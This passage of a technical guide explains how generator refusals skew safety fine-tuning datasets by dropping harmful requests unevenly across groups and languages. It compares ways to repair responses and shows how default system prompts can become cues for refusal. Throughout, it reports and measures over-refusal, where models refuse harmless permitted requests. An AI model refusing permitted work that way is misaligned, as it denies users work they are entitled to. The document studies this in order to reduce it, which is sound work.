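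A model can also avoid an unpleasant label without refusing. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), Zephyr labelled 72.9% of offensive texts as harmless but wrongly flagged only 3.1% of harmless ones. A refusal detector would miss these mislabelled rows because each has a label in the right format. Mistral and Qwen had the opposite problem and flagged too many texts. The three models differ in several respects, so the study can't establish that safety training caused either pattern. In both cases, though, the builder gets labels that are wrong in a consistent direction.

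### Why the missing rows are not a random sample

A generator refuses because of what a request contains, so the missing rows differ from those that remain. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, measured this difference for detoxification. They gave nine models hateful and offensive English texts from three datasets and counted outright refusals and rewrites with added moralising. Rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and dataset. The refused texts were generally more toxic than average, though swear words made less difference.

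For each category c of target, the researchers calculated

R(c) = (share of refusals that concern c) / (share of the dataset that concerns c).

A value above 1 means that the dataset loses a larger fraction of that category than of all texts. The averages were 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideology and 0.81 for gender and sex. R(c) also equals the category's refusal rate divided by the overall rate, so at these averages a model that refuses 20% of all texts would refuse about 33% of those about nationality and 16% of those about gender and sex.

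Models also treat groups within the same category differently. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* describes an experiment that repeated 800 requests for demeaning text for each of 41 groups, changing only the group. Three leading models of the time refused more often when the target was Jews, Muslims, Mexicans or transgender people than when it was men, Taoists or the French. GPT-4o, however, showed no significant difference by gender.

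A builder collecting examples for a hate-speech filter would therefore get the fewest examples about groups that particularly need its protection. A builder collecting refusals would instead get plenty for insults about Mexicans and too few for insults about French people. A model trained on those refusals might then learn that insulting some nationalities is acceptable.

The skew can be modest if permissive models supply most of the text. In the dataset that Becker and colleagues rebuilt, between 38% and 53% of the texts about each identity group were hateful. The share was highest for religious groups and lowest for groups defined by disability or sexuality.

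Refusal rates also vary with the language of the text. Im and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B refused to detoxify more than 40% of Spanish texts, while GPT-4o-mini refused only 0.44% of Chinese ones. The texts came from different datasets, so the gap can't be attributed to language alone. The researchers suspect that models often fail to detect harmful content in Chinese. A generator with that weakness would provide nearly all the Chinese rewrites a builder wanted, but it would also comply with harmful Chinese requests that the builder wanted it to refuse.

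### How a 5% loss can remove most of the harmful requests

Suppose a builder has 10,000 requests, 500 of them harmful, and a good response to each. The generator only has to write the system prompts. It refuses for 80% of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones, and a script deletes every row without a system prompt.

| | Requests | Refused | Rows left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 400 | 100 |
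| Benign | 9,500 | 95 | 9,405 |
| Total | 10,000 | 495 | 9,505 |

The script deletes 495 rows, which lowers the share of harmful requests from 5% to 1.05% (100 of 9,505). A dataset builder might mistake the deletions for ordinary wastage because they make up less than 5% of the data. Deleting 495 rows at random would have removed about 25 harmful requests and left about 475.

In general, if p is the original share of harmful requests, a the refusal rate for them and b the rate for benign ones, the remaining share is

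p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

When harmful requests are rare, the denominator stays close to 1, and p′ is roughly p(1 − a). The builder can therefore learn very little from the overall loss about what happened to the harmful rows, and has to calculate the loss separately for each topic, group and language.

The 100 remaining requests are also unlikely to be representative of the original 500. Suppose half of the harmful requests were severe and half mild, and the generator refused 96% of the severe ones and 64% of the mild ones. The overall refusal rate would still be 80%, but only 10 severe requests would remain alongside 90 mild ones. A model trained on this dataset would learn refusal mainly from mild cases, with few examples of the requests the policy most firmly forbids.

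### What the gaps do to the target model

Bianchi and colleagues found that harmful answers fell substantially once safety rows made up about 2% to 5% of the mixture. The builder in the example planned for a share within that range but ended up below it. The comparison is rough because Bianchi and colleagues tuned older pretrained models on a larger general dataset, but it suggests that such a shortfall could leave the builder with a model that has barely started to refuse instead of one that refuses fairly reliably.

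If the target model is a finished assistant, it can already refuse, but it may still need examples of refusals because further tuning can weaken that ability. This happened to the Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues had taught to refuse.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, offer an explanation. They took four open assistants and shifted each model's weights θ by an amount α in a random direction d. They then measured

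f(α) = S(θ + αd),

where S is the percentage of harmful prompts that the altered model failed to refuse. Small shifts left S about as low as before, but beyond a certain distance it rose steeply. Peng and colleagues call the safe region a "safety basin". Tuning also shifts the weights, and it can carry a model out of the basin.

In their experiments, tuning on a mixture of harmful and safe examples preserved safety, whereas tuning on harmful examples alone compromised it. They also cite earlier work in which tuning on even a benign dataset weakened refusals. This is plausible because the loss described earlier favors any change that improves the model's predictions of the responses in the dataset. If none of those responses is a refusal, the loss doesn't penalize a change that makes refusals less likely. A dataset that has lost its harmful requests because the generator refused them can therefore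 make an assistant less cautious, even though every remaining row is harmless.

Gaps in one language can persist even when another language has plenty of safety data. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) tested models whose safety training rows were all in high-resource languages, which have abundant text for training. Qwen3-8B complied with 5.88% of harmful prompts on one multilingual test and 23.39% on another. Gemma-2-9B complied with 1.16% on the first test, so how well refusal transfers depends partly on the model.

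Finished models show similar differences between languages. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the open model Olmo complied with none of the harmful HarmBench requests in English but with 13.7% after translation into other languages. Llama was most vulnerable in English, so builders can't assume that English is the safest language. Replacing general references with local groups, institutions and events exposed failures that translation alone had missed. A dataset whose safety rows are all translations from English would lack those local cases even if the generator had refused nothing.

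Filters and detoxification models need realistic abuse to learn from. *So Let's Replace This Phrase with Insult* (2025) compares detoxification models trained on toxic text written by people with models trained on toxic text from Llama 3 and Qwen3. The models trained entirely on generated text did significantly worse. People used a wide variety of insults, while the generators tended to repeat themselves. A builder can therefore collect every example they planned and still have a gap in the data, if many of the examples contain much the same insult.

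## Repairing missing or wrong responses

A response can fail by refusing a request that the policy permits, such as one for an affectionate joke about a grandmother's cooking, or by answering a request that the policy forbids. It can also be empty or stop mid-sentence. In each case the builder still has the request and can try to save the row. (A row that lacks only its system prompt can get a default one.)

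| Option | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the row | None | The most sensitive requests disappear first |
| Keep the generator's refusal | A check against the policy | The target model copies the generator's policy and style |
| Retry | More model calls | A bad response eventually slips past the check |
| Use another generator | A new set-up and new checks | Mixed styles, and responses unlike the target model's own |
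| Borrow a refusal from another row | Almost none | The reason is vague or does not fit the request |
| Use a template | A few minutes of writing | Repeated wording encourages over-refusal |
| Write the response by hand | The highest per row | Distress for the writers, and few rows |

Dropping rows is safe only if the losses are small within every topic, group and language. Borrowed refusals and templates are useful in fewer cases than the other options, because the same refusal can fit many harmful requests, while most questions need their own answer. Górski and colleagues could use templates for Polish commands about self-harm because they were filling in the request rather than the response.

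If a generator refuses a permitted request, the builder can reasonably rerun it once unchanged, since outputs vary. If the generator refuses again, the builder has reason to reread the request and the provider's terms. If the terms forbid the work, the builder needs a generator whose terms allow it or a person to write the response, because disguising the request doesn't fix the problem.

### Borrowing refusals to spare human writers

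Thulke, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ClimateGPT*, describe an early case of borrowing from a safer model. They built a family of models to answer questions about climate change and relied on people for about 10,000 of the training examples on that subject. Their general training data included two public datasets with a few refusals. Even so, early versions of the model gave harmful answers to prompts from Do-Not-Answer, a set of about 1,000 requests designed to provoke such answers.

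To supply the missing refusals, the team had Llama-2-Chat-70B, an assistant that Meta had already trained for safety, answer the prompts. The team spared its annotators this work because writing safe replies to such prompts can be especially stressful. The 939 added rows supplied about 1% of the training samples.

Elsewhere, Thulke and colleagues avoided datasets written by large commercial models, partly because style passes between models more easily than factual accuracy. That objection is weaker for refusals, which need little knowledge of climate science. Borrowing still had a drawback, because a model trained on replies to the Do-Not-Answer prompts can no longer be tested fairly on them.

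### Retrying and grafting

López-Ávila and colleagues compared several ways to make up for the refusals missing from their political dataset, with Qwen3-8B as the target model. Their harmful prompts covered many subtopics in the voices of 38 invented people, from moderates to radicals.

They adapted a method from *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), in which the target model writes its own refusals. The pipeline puts an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, and a guard model checks the response. The finished row leaves out the instruction, so the target model learns to refuse without it.

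After one attempt per prompt, 8,009 prompts (19.88%) had no accepted refusal. Lee and colleagues had lost only 0.16% of their harmful prompts with the same model. Their prompts covered more familiar kinds of harm, and their guard model accepted any safe response, whereas López-Ávila and colleagues required a refusal. Qwen3-8B evidently treated many of the political requests as mostly harmless, even when told to refuse.

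The researchers tried two repairs, separately and together. Escalate retries a failed prompt for up to four rounds of attempts, first with the original instruction and then with a more strongly worded one. After these rounds, 79 prompts (0.20%) still lacked an accepted refusal. Graft gives a failed prompt a refusal from another row. It chooses refusals that share few words with their original prompts so that, for example, a refusal to praise one politician is not paired with a request about another.

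Retries can also make coverage look better than it is. Suppose the guard model wrongly accepts a bad response 2% of the time. If a prompt never draws a real refusal, the chance that a bad response passes within four independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

It is worth checking by hand a sample of the responses that succeeded only on later attempts. In this study, WildGuard both selected the refusals used for training and counted the trained models' refusals, so any systematic error in its classifications would affect both the training data and the results.

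### Why fuller coverage did not give a better model

López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the Escalate refusals alone. After four passes through the data, it refused 84.75% of harmful political test prompts, up from 9.47%. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general sets of harmful requests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless XSTest requests, up from 2%.

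The starting figures are for the untrained model, so the change reflects the effect of training on refusals, not the added effect of the retries. Training on the single-attempt refusals or the grafted ones also changed the model sharply, and the researchers do not rank the repairs by the models they produced.

The model over-refused because all 40,401 rows in the Escalate set were refusals, and refusing every request would have fitted the data perfectly. Escalate had nearly closed the gap in refusals, but the training set still had no answers to permitted requests.

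The next table shows the results of adding such answers. The last three rows are averages of two training runs, each with 12 passes through the data.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Harmful political prompts refused | Unsafe responses to other harmful prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 26.3% | 2.0% |
| Escalate refusals only | 83.6% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Single-attempt refusals, plus the target model's answers to permitted requests | 76.0% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
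| Single-attempt refusals, plus another model's answers and permitted political requests | 74.8% | 19.0% | 9.0% |

Adding about 5,000 answers brought over-refusal close to its original level. The model still refused most of the harmful political prompts, but it lost most of its improvement on other kinds of harm. The refusal sets differ between these rows, but the gap is so large that the added answers probably explain most of it. The first model seems to have looked safe on unfamiliar topics largely because it refused so much. A builder who wants refusals on those topics needs harmful requests about them, because retrying political prompts won't produce such requests.

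Grafted refusals may add to over-refusal. When the researchers mixed in the same answers from another model, the target model refused 15.2% of harmless XSTest prompts after training on single-attempt refusals and 25.2% after training on grafted ones. Repeat runs of one recipe differed by up to 8 percentage points on this test, so this evidence is weak. The result fits the finding in *Refuse without Refusal* that vague reasons cause more over-refusal than reasons that name the act, because Graft selects refusals with little detail about any particular request.

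López-Ávila and colleagues also tested the model on 1,539 pairs of prompts, each with a permitted and a harmful prompt on the same subject. In one pair, the permitted prompt asks what role Australia's border force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for an argument that its conduct was malicious. Adding nearly 5,000 permitted prompts of this kind to the training data cut refusals of the permitted test prompts from 32.94% to 4.16%, but also lowered refusals of the harmful ones from 91.88% to 87.72%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern, though it still refused 28.7% of the permitted prompts after the repair.

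### Answers from another model or from the target model

The source of the added answers also mattered. López-Ávila and colleagues first took 5,000 permitted requests and their answers from SafeChain, a public dataset written by another model. They then had Qwen3-8B answer almost exactly the same requests and used WildGuard to remove any refusals. After four passes with the single-attempt refusals, the model refused 15.2% of harmless XSTest prompts when trained on SafeChain's answers and 5.2% when trained on its own. With grafted refusals, the rates were 25.2% and 4.4%. Training on its own answers also modestly increased unsafe responses to harmful prompts.

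This comparison changed the source of the answers and added a check at the same time. Another result suggests that the source mattered more. The target model had written the answers to the permitted political prompts from the start, and checking them brought no significant further improvement. But those prompts were different, so the check may still have helped with the SafeChain prompts.

The argument for using the target model's own words concerns distribution shift, which here means the difference between the responses in the training data and those the model would naturally write. For a given request, let p(y) be the probability that the untuned model writes response y, and r(y) the share of training responses that are y. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

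KL(r‖p) = Σ r(y) log [r(y) / p(y)].

Suppose a guard model accepts a share α of the untuned model's responses, and p⁺ is the distribution of the accepted ones. Lee and colleagues prove that for any set of acceptable training responses,

KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

The term −log α is the unavoidable change from excluding unacceptable responses. The other term is zero only if the training responses have the same distribution as the model's own acceptable responses.

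For example, suppose a model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, refuses with a short explanation 8% of the time and refuses with a formal apology 2% of the time. Here α is 0.1, so the unavoidable part is −log 0.1, or 2.30. If another generator always writes the formal apology, the total is −log 0.02, or 3.91. The extra 1.61 is unrelated to safety, since both refusals are acceptable. It comes from teaching the model to prefer an apology it rarely uses, and the changes to its weights may disturb other abilities.

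The instruction to refuse complicates this argument because it can change both how often the model refuses and which refusals it writes. Lee and colleagues show that self-written data stays closer to the original model on average only if this distortion is smaller than the mismatch with the other generator. The argument applies most directly to permitted requests, which need no such instruction. A small divergence also doesn't guarantee a good model, because if the target model's own answers are poor, training on them preserves their faults.

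Perplexity measurements support the idea that a model's own refusals are easier for it to learn. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on its own safety responses and 7.35 on those in a dataset generated by a much larger model.

They also had Qwen3-1.7B and a DeepSeek model of similar size write safety data for each other. Qwen's average score on mathematics and science tests dropped by 22.6 percentage points after training on DeepSeek's data. DeepSeek became safer after training on Qwen's data but also lost reasoning ability. Using a generator similar in size to the target model therefore does not prevent the loss of reasoning ability.

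### Refusals for models that reason

Repairing responses is more complicated for models that reason before answering, because the response field contains a chain of reasoning as well as the final reply. Three datasets show different ways to get both.

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to write five responses to each of 50,000 requests, half of them harmful. They kept a request only if Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, classified all five responses as safe, then picked one of the five at random. The finished dataset has 40,000 rows.

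Keeping a request only when all five responses are safe favours easy requests. If each response is safe with probability α, all five are safe with probability α⁵, which is 59% when α is 0.9 but only 3% when α is 0.5. SafeChain retained 88% of the permitted requests and 72% of the harmful ones.

Jiang and colleagues also trained models on the same requests with responses from GPT-3.5. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave safe responses to 36.4% of StrongReject prompts before this training, 53.4% after training on SafeChain and 95.2% after training on GPT-3.5's responses. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, stayed at about 39% with SafeChain but fell to 14.5% with GPT-3.5's responses. Those responses contained no long reasoning, so either the missing reasoning or the unfamiliar wording could have caused the drop.

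Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) wanted a small set of very good rows for *STAR-1*, so they gave DeepSeek-R1 nearly 41,000 harmful requests, each with the safety policy for its category, and asked for reasoning that applied the policy. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 rows got full marks on all three, and the researchers reduced these to 1,000 while keeping a range of topics and sources.

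Those 1,000 rows raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's average safety score from 45.4% to 93.3% but lowered its average on reasoning tests from 60.4% to 57.4%. A set of 1,000 lower-scoring rows gave a safety score of 83.9%, so careful selection helped. The trained models over-refused. Adding 915 harmless variants of the requests raised the share of harmless prompts they answered from 68.9% to 78.1% but lowered safety by 3.7 points.

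*ThinkSafe* uses reasoning and refusals from the target model itself. Lee and colleagues compared it with the other two datasets and with DirectRefusal, which puts the same reasoning before every refusal and is the most template-like of the four. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B as percentages. The unsafe rate is the average over three sets of harmful requests.

| Training data | Unsafe responses | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average on reasoning tests |
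|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 0.4 | 76.1 |
| DirectRefusal | 18.1 | 37.6 | 78.0 |
| SafeChain | 38.9 | 1.2 | 78.7 |
| STAR-1 | 18.3 | 6.8 | 78.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6 | 1.2 | 78.4 |

Training on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe, although it had helped the DeepSeek models. The likely reason is that the DeepSeek model that wrote SafeChain's responses was safe on only 55% of StrongReject prompts, whereas Qwen3-8B was already safe on more than 95%. Borrowing responses from another model makes sense only if that model behaves better than the target model on the requests in question.

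The template-like data did worst on over-refusal. After training on it, the smallest Qwen model refused 83.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. The datasets also differ in size and content, so the fixed wording can't be assumed to explain the whole result. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, STAR-1 gave fewer unsafe responses than ThinkSafe, but with a larger loss of reasoning ability.

ThinkSafe's result depended on the instruction to refuse. When Lee and colleagues left it out and kept only requests with five safe responses, Qwen3-8B became no safer. The method also relies on a target model that can already recognise harm and refuse. A model that has only been pretrained may not produce usable refusals when asked, so the builder would need another generator or a person to write them.

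Whether to include the reasoning depends on the target model. When Wang and colleagues removed it from STAR-1's responses, the safety score of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 93.3% to 79.2%. An ordinary Llama assistant scored higher without it, at 97.7% rather than 91.4%. Lee and colleagues found that removing the reasoning from refusals made most of their reasoning models less safe, though not the smallest Qwen model. Chen and colleagues got good results from direct refusals, but they also trained the model to predict whether a request was harmful before it began to reason.

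### Choosing a repair

The useful sequence that takes the least work is to start with the target model and have people handle the remaining failures. In the political study, 8,009 prompts failed after one attempt, and 79 were left after Escalate. At five minutes per response, one person would need about 670 hours to write responses for the 8,009 prompts, but less than seven hours for the 79. Those 79 are probably among the most informative prompts in the dataset, so writing their responses by hand is a better use of time than grafting.

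| Failed response | What to do | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal, where the policy calls for one | Keep it if the reason fits and nothing harmful follows the apology | Have the target model write a new one |
| A refusal, where the policy permits an answer | Have the target model answer, and check that it did | Use another generator whose terms allow the work, then a person. Do not use a graft or a template |
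| An answer, where the policy calls for a refusal | Ask the target model to refuse, with a few retries | Write the refusal by hand, or borrow one whose reason fits |
| No text, because a provider's filter blocked the call | If the policy calls for a refusal, get one from the target model or a person | If it permits an answer, use a generator whose terms allow the work, or drop the row and record the loss |
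| Empty or cut short by a technical fault | Rerun the request, with a higher length limit if necessary | Use another generator |
| "I cannot", because something is missing | Supply the missing text or use a more capable generator | Remove the request |
| A partial answer | Have a person compare it with the policy, and keep it if the omission is intended and clearly stated | Treat it as a refusal or an answer, whichever the policy does not want |

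## Filling missing system prompts by hand with a default

In the example of 10,000 requests, the generator refused to write a system prompt for 495, of which 400 were harmful and 95 benign. Each of those rows already had a good response. The builder can keep them all in minutes by pasting one generic sentence, such as "You are a helpful assistant", into the empty fields. Which rows get the sentence matters more than its wording, because a sentence that appears almost only with harmful requests can teach the target model to refuse whenever that sentence is present.

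### Three pipelines that write a system prompt for each request

These gaps arise when a pipeline starts from existing instructions and has a generator write a system prompt for each one. *RNR* starts from the Alpaca instructions and 50,000 more from UltraChat, another public dataset. For each instruction, the pipeline draws a random number from 0 to 8 and asks Claude 2 to write a role and that many rules, giving it three expert-written examples as a guide. Claude 2 then answers the instruction under the new system prompt. The researchers leave out the original response, which would probably break the new rules.

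Their prompt tells Claude 2 to answer only if confident and otherwise to write "I don't know". An objectionable instruction could therefore produce an apology, an "I don't know" or a normal system prompt. Neither the preprint nor the *RNR* workshop paper reports how often Claude 2 refused or what happened to the refused instructions, and neither mentions default prompts added by hand. The researchers list the lack of a quality filter as a limitation, so some failed prompts may have stayed in the training data.

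In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) built the Multifaceted Collection with GPT-4 Turbo. They gathered 100,000 instructions and removed those that already contained something like a system prompt, which left 65,653. For each remaining instruction, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three sets of preferences covering style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness, then turned each set into a system prompt and wrote a matching response.

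Three prompts for each of 65,653 instructions would make 196,959, and the published number of different prompts is 196,956. If the instruction count dates from before generation, as the description suggests, almost no field stayed empty. Because the two totals differ by only three, no single sentence, whether an apology or a default, can have filled more than four fields. Refusals that were all worded differently would still count as different prompts, but the description of how the dataset was built doesn't mention any. A safety classifier passed 99.2% of the rows, which doesn't rule out refusals because it would also pass an apology.

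Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *System Message Generation for User Preferences using Open-Source Models*, used open models for their pipeline, SysGen. It has four steps:

1. A model reads a request and its existing response, then writes a system prompt in short phrases. Each phrase has a tag such as "role", "task" or "format".
2. A script deletes phrases with missing, mismatched or invented tags.
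3. The same model labels each remaining phrase as good or bad, and the script deletes the bad ones.
4. The script strips out the tags, and the model writes a new response under the finished system prompt.

| Model | Rows at the start | After the tag check | After the new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 806,796 | 602,750 | 586,831 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 806,796 | 806,602 | 775,830 |
| Phi-4 | 806,796 | 774,613 | 773,878 |

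Llama lost 219,965 rows, or 27%, but this isn't a count of refusals. The tag check removed 204,046 of those rows, and about 74% of the source rows were mathematics problems, which a model has little reason to refuse. An apology without tags would fail the same check, so the total may include some refusals that can't be separated from the formatting errors. Nearly all of Qwen's losses occurred while it was writing new responses, and Jeong and colleagues don't explain why.

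None of these accounts describes anyone filling refused system prompts by hand, and no other published pipeline seems to document it. Any argument for a particular method therefore has to rely on what researchers have measured about system prompts in general.

### Filling a gap step by step

The builder first has to find the rows without a usable system prompt. Empty fields are easy to find, but apologies in place of a prompt are harder because good system prompts often contain apologies too. One example in the *RNR* prompt is a career coach that must tell abusive users "I'm sorry, I will have to end this conversation," so a search for "sorry" would flag it. Length is also a poor guide, since one complete system prompt in the *RNR* data is little more than two short sentences about classifying text.

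A better test is whether the text gives an assistant a role or a rule. A language model can apply this test to the system prompt field alone. Its input then leaves out the offensive request, so it is less likely to refuse the task.

The builder needs a default only for gaps that can't be filled another way. The builder can ask the generator for a greeting-card assistant's system prompt without showing it the demeaning joke, which leaves nothing to refuse, or borrow a prompt from a benign row. *RNR* prompts for roles general enough to suit many instructions, so system prompts written that way should transfer well.

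The default belongs in the system prompt field, in the same format as the other system prompts. When Jeong and colleagues moved system prompts into the user's message, Phi-4's score for following them fell from 4.41 to 4.26 out of 5, and Llama's fell from 4.12 to 4.09. They measured this at inference rather than in training, but putting the default in an unusual position would also make the filled rows easy to distinguish from the others.

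Next, the builder checks that the response still fits under the default prompt. A good refusal of the demeaning joke can stay unless it mentions the greeting-card company, but a refusal that depended on the missing prompt no longer fits. For example, a career adviser's refusal to answer a question about football is an over-refusal under "You are a helpful assistant." Compliance can also become wrong, since the policy may let a moderation company's internal model write insulting comments but not let a general assistant do so. If the response is missing or no longer fits, the builder generates a new one with the default in place.

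The builder then marks the row in a column that training ignores. The mark should show whether the system prompt came from the generator, another row or the builder, and whether the builder added it to fill a gap or to balance the data. Keeping the generator's failed text is also useful. Without these records, nobody can later tell a filled row from one where the generator wrote the same sentence itself.

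Finally, someone reads a sample of the rows to check that the system prompt, request and response belong together and that the response follows the policy for that system prompt. At a minute each, one person could read all 495 rows in about eight hours. In a larger dataset, if n randomly chosen rows contain no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3/n, so 300 clean rows suggest a rate below 1%.

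### Empty, neutral and safety-worded defaults

Leaving the field empty prepares the model for users who supply no system prompt. But some chat templates, which join the parts of a row into one training text, insert their own default when the field is empty, so a builder who chooses this option should inspect the final text.

Many published default system prompts include instructions about refusal, although a neutral one such as "You are a helpful assistant" does not. Lee and colleagues list several that do. One, for the Airoboros models, describes an assistant that "never refuses to answer", whatever the legality or morality of the request. Another, for MPT-7B-Chat, has the assistant refuse to do anything that could be considered harmful. A builder who copies a popular default without reading it could contradict the dataset's refusal policy in every filled row.

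The best-known default with safety wording is Llama 2's original system prompt. The version reproduced by Peng and colleagues asks for answers that are as helpful as possible "while being safe" and rules out harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. Meta later recommended removing it as the default to reduce false refusals, according to a notice quoted in *Making Them Ask and Answer* (2024). The notice lists overly broad instructions to be cautious as one cause of such refusals.

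*MOSSBench* (2024) compares the three options directly, using three kinds of harmless requests that oversensitive models tend to refuse. Gemini Pro 1.5 refused an average of 29.3% with an empty system prompt and 45.3% with a safety-worded one. With "You are a helpful AI assistant", it refused 16%, 25% and 33% of the three kinds, an average of 24.7% (the paper prints 28.67%, which doesn't match those figures). The exact rates may not carry over to other models, since this one is from 2024 and the requests included images. The experiment also changed the system prompt only at inference, so training on each wording could have a different effect.

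A safety system prompt can be more precise than Llama 2's. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes one that tells the model to refuse clearly harmful requests but still translate, summarise or classify harmful text. Such wording may suit a finished application, but in training data it adds a policy statement to rows whose responses already demonstrate the policy.

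### Safety prompts in tuning and in use

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, tested the effect of using a safety prompt during tuning, during use, during both or during neither. They tuned finished assistants on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with or without Llama 2's safety prompt, then gave them 400 direct harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers rated 5.

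| Prompt in tuning | Prompt in use | Llama 2 7B, harmful answers | Llama 2 7B, mathematics correct | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | None | 2.8 | 20.3 | 27.3 | 71.1 |
| Not tuned | Safety | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 | 69.5 |
| None | None | 11.0 | 33.4 | 22.8 | 72.7 |
| None | Safety | 1.1 | 30.0 | 4.5 | 72.4 |
| Safety | None | 6.8 | 31.6 | 36.3 | 71.0 |
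| Safety | Safety | 18.1 | 33.5 | 27.0 | 73.1 |

Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo both gave by far the fewest harmful answers when the safety prompt was added only in use, and Llama still kept most of its gain in mathematics. Llama was least safe with the prompt in both tuning and use, the combination a builder might expect to be safest. But a difference between tuning and use doesn't help by itself, since GPT-3.5 Turbo was least safe when it had the prompt in tuning but not in use.

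Lyu and colleagues write that they don't fully understand the mechanism. One plausible explanation is that the model learned that the safety prompt makes no difference to what it should write, because thousands of rows in the tuning data placed that prompt before an ordinary mathematics answer. Switching to a different safety prompt after tuning didn't solve the problem, which suggests that the effect isn't tied to the prompt's exact wording.

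Adding refusals to the tuning data greatly reduced harmful answers. When Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 safety rows from the data of Bianchi and colleagues, the rate of harmful answers from the Llama model with the safety prompt both during and after tuning fell from 15.8% to 2.5% in a single run. With no prompt at either stage, it fell from 11.0% to 0.3%. However, the added rows resembled the test requests. On 100 requests that began as mathematics problems and ended with something harmful, the model with the prompt at both stages still gave harmful answers 12% of the time, compared with 4% when the prompt was used only after tuning.

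A safety-worded default is therefore a poor choice for filling gaps. If it appears only in the rows that were filled, it becomes a strong sign that a refusal should follow. If it also appears in many benign rows, it may lose the effect developers want when they add a safety prompt to an application, a problem that a neutral sentence avoids. These conclusions go beyond the experiment, because Lyu and colleagues tuned assistants that could already refuse, and a pretrained model being instruction-tuned for the first time may respond differently.

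### How a default becomes a cue for refusal

Training pushes the target model to use anything in the text that helps it predict the response, including the system prompt. Suppose the builder adds the default only to the 495 rows that lack a system prompt. Of those rows, 400 (81%) contain harmful requests, compared with 100 (about 1%) of the 9,505 rows with specific prompts. If every harmful request gets a refusal and every benign one gets an answer, the model can learn from the default alone that a refusal is likely.

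Rewording the default wouldn't change these numbers. An empty field would be just as good a cue if it appeared only in the rows that were missing a system prompt. The builder has to change which rows have the default, and can do so in two steps.

The first step is to give the default to 2,800 benign rows as well, so that it appears in 3,295 rows, of which 400 (12%) are harmful. The second step is to move 200 of those harmful rows to specific prompts, either borrowed from benign rows or written by a generator that hasn't seen the request. That leaves 200 harmful rows among the 3,095 with the default (6.5%) and 300 among the 6,905 with specific prompts (4.3%), both close to the 5% in the whole dataset.

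The effect on look-alike requests could be large. Suppose a permitted request contains words that are five times as common in harmful requests as in benign ones. If h harmful and b benign rows share its kind of system prompt, and the system prompt and the wording are otherwise independent clues, the estimated chance that the request is harmful is

P = 5h / (5h + b).

| Rows with the default | Harmful share under the default | Harmful share under specific prompts | P under the default | P under specific prompts |
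|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 495 gaps | 81% | 1.1% | 95% | 5% |
| The gaps and 2,800 benign rows | 12% | 1.5% | 41% | 7% |
| The same, with 200 harmful rows moved | 6.5% | 4.3% | 26% | 19% |

Without any clue from the system prompt, P would be 21%. If the builder fills only the gaps, the same permitted question looks almost certainly harmful under the default and almost certainly harmless under a specific prompt. The calculation shows how strong a cue the default is in this data, though a language model doesn't apply the formula itself. A model trained on the data might refuse users of a plain chatbot needlessly, and refuse too rarely when developers have written their own system prompts.

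The builder can also calculate how many benign rows would remove the cue altogether. To make a share p of the default rows harmful, h harmful rows need

b = h(1 − p) / p

benign ones. With 400 harmful rows and p = 5%, b is 7,600, so the default would cover 8,000 of the 10,000 rows and leave few specific prompts. After the builder moves 200 harmful rows, b falls to 3,800. Finding specific prompts for harmful rows is therefore worth the effort, since each one makes 19 benign rows with the default unnecessary.

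The added benign rows should come from the same topics, groups and languages as the rest of the dataset. If they were all cooking questions, the default prompt would still be a cue for refusal on other topics. The builder should also check their responses and regenerate any that followed rules in the old system prompts. For example, a birthday verse written to a fifty-word limit looks oddly short once the limit is gone.

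No published experiment seems to have trained a model on a default system prompt that appeared mainly with refusals, so the danger is inferred, but the indirect evidence for it is good. In *Refuse without Refusal*, adding refusal statements only to rows that mentioned "money" led to more refusals of harmless requests about money. Lyu and colleagues found that a model's refusals after tuning depended heavily on which system prompt it had seen in training. The first result concerns a word in the request and the second concerns a safety prompt, but it would be surprising if a repeated default had no similar effect.

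### What a default costs in following other system prompts

A default can also weaken a model's ability to follow specific system prompts. *RNR* compared three versions of the same training data: one with no system prompts, one with "You are a helpful, harmless, and honest AI assistant" in every row, and one with varied roles and rules. Claude 2 wrote the responses for all three. *RNR* tested the trained models on 1,350 pairs of system prompts and instructions and counted how often a response met every requirement.

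Lee et al. and Jeong et al. made similar comparisons, using scores from 1 to 5 for how well responses fit the system prompt and the request. The *RNR* figures in the table are percentages averaged over three test sets.

| Training | No system prompt | Default | Specific prompts |
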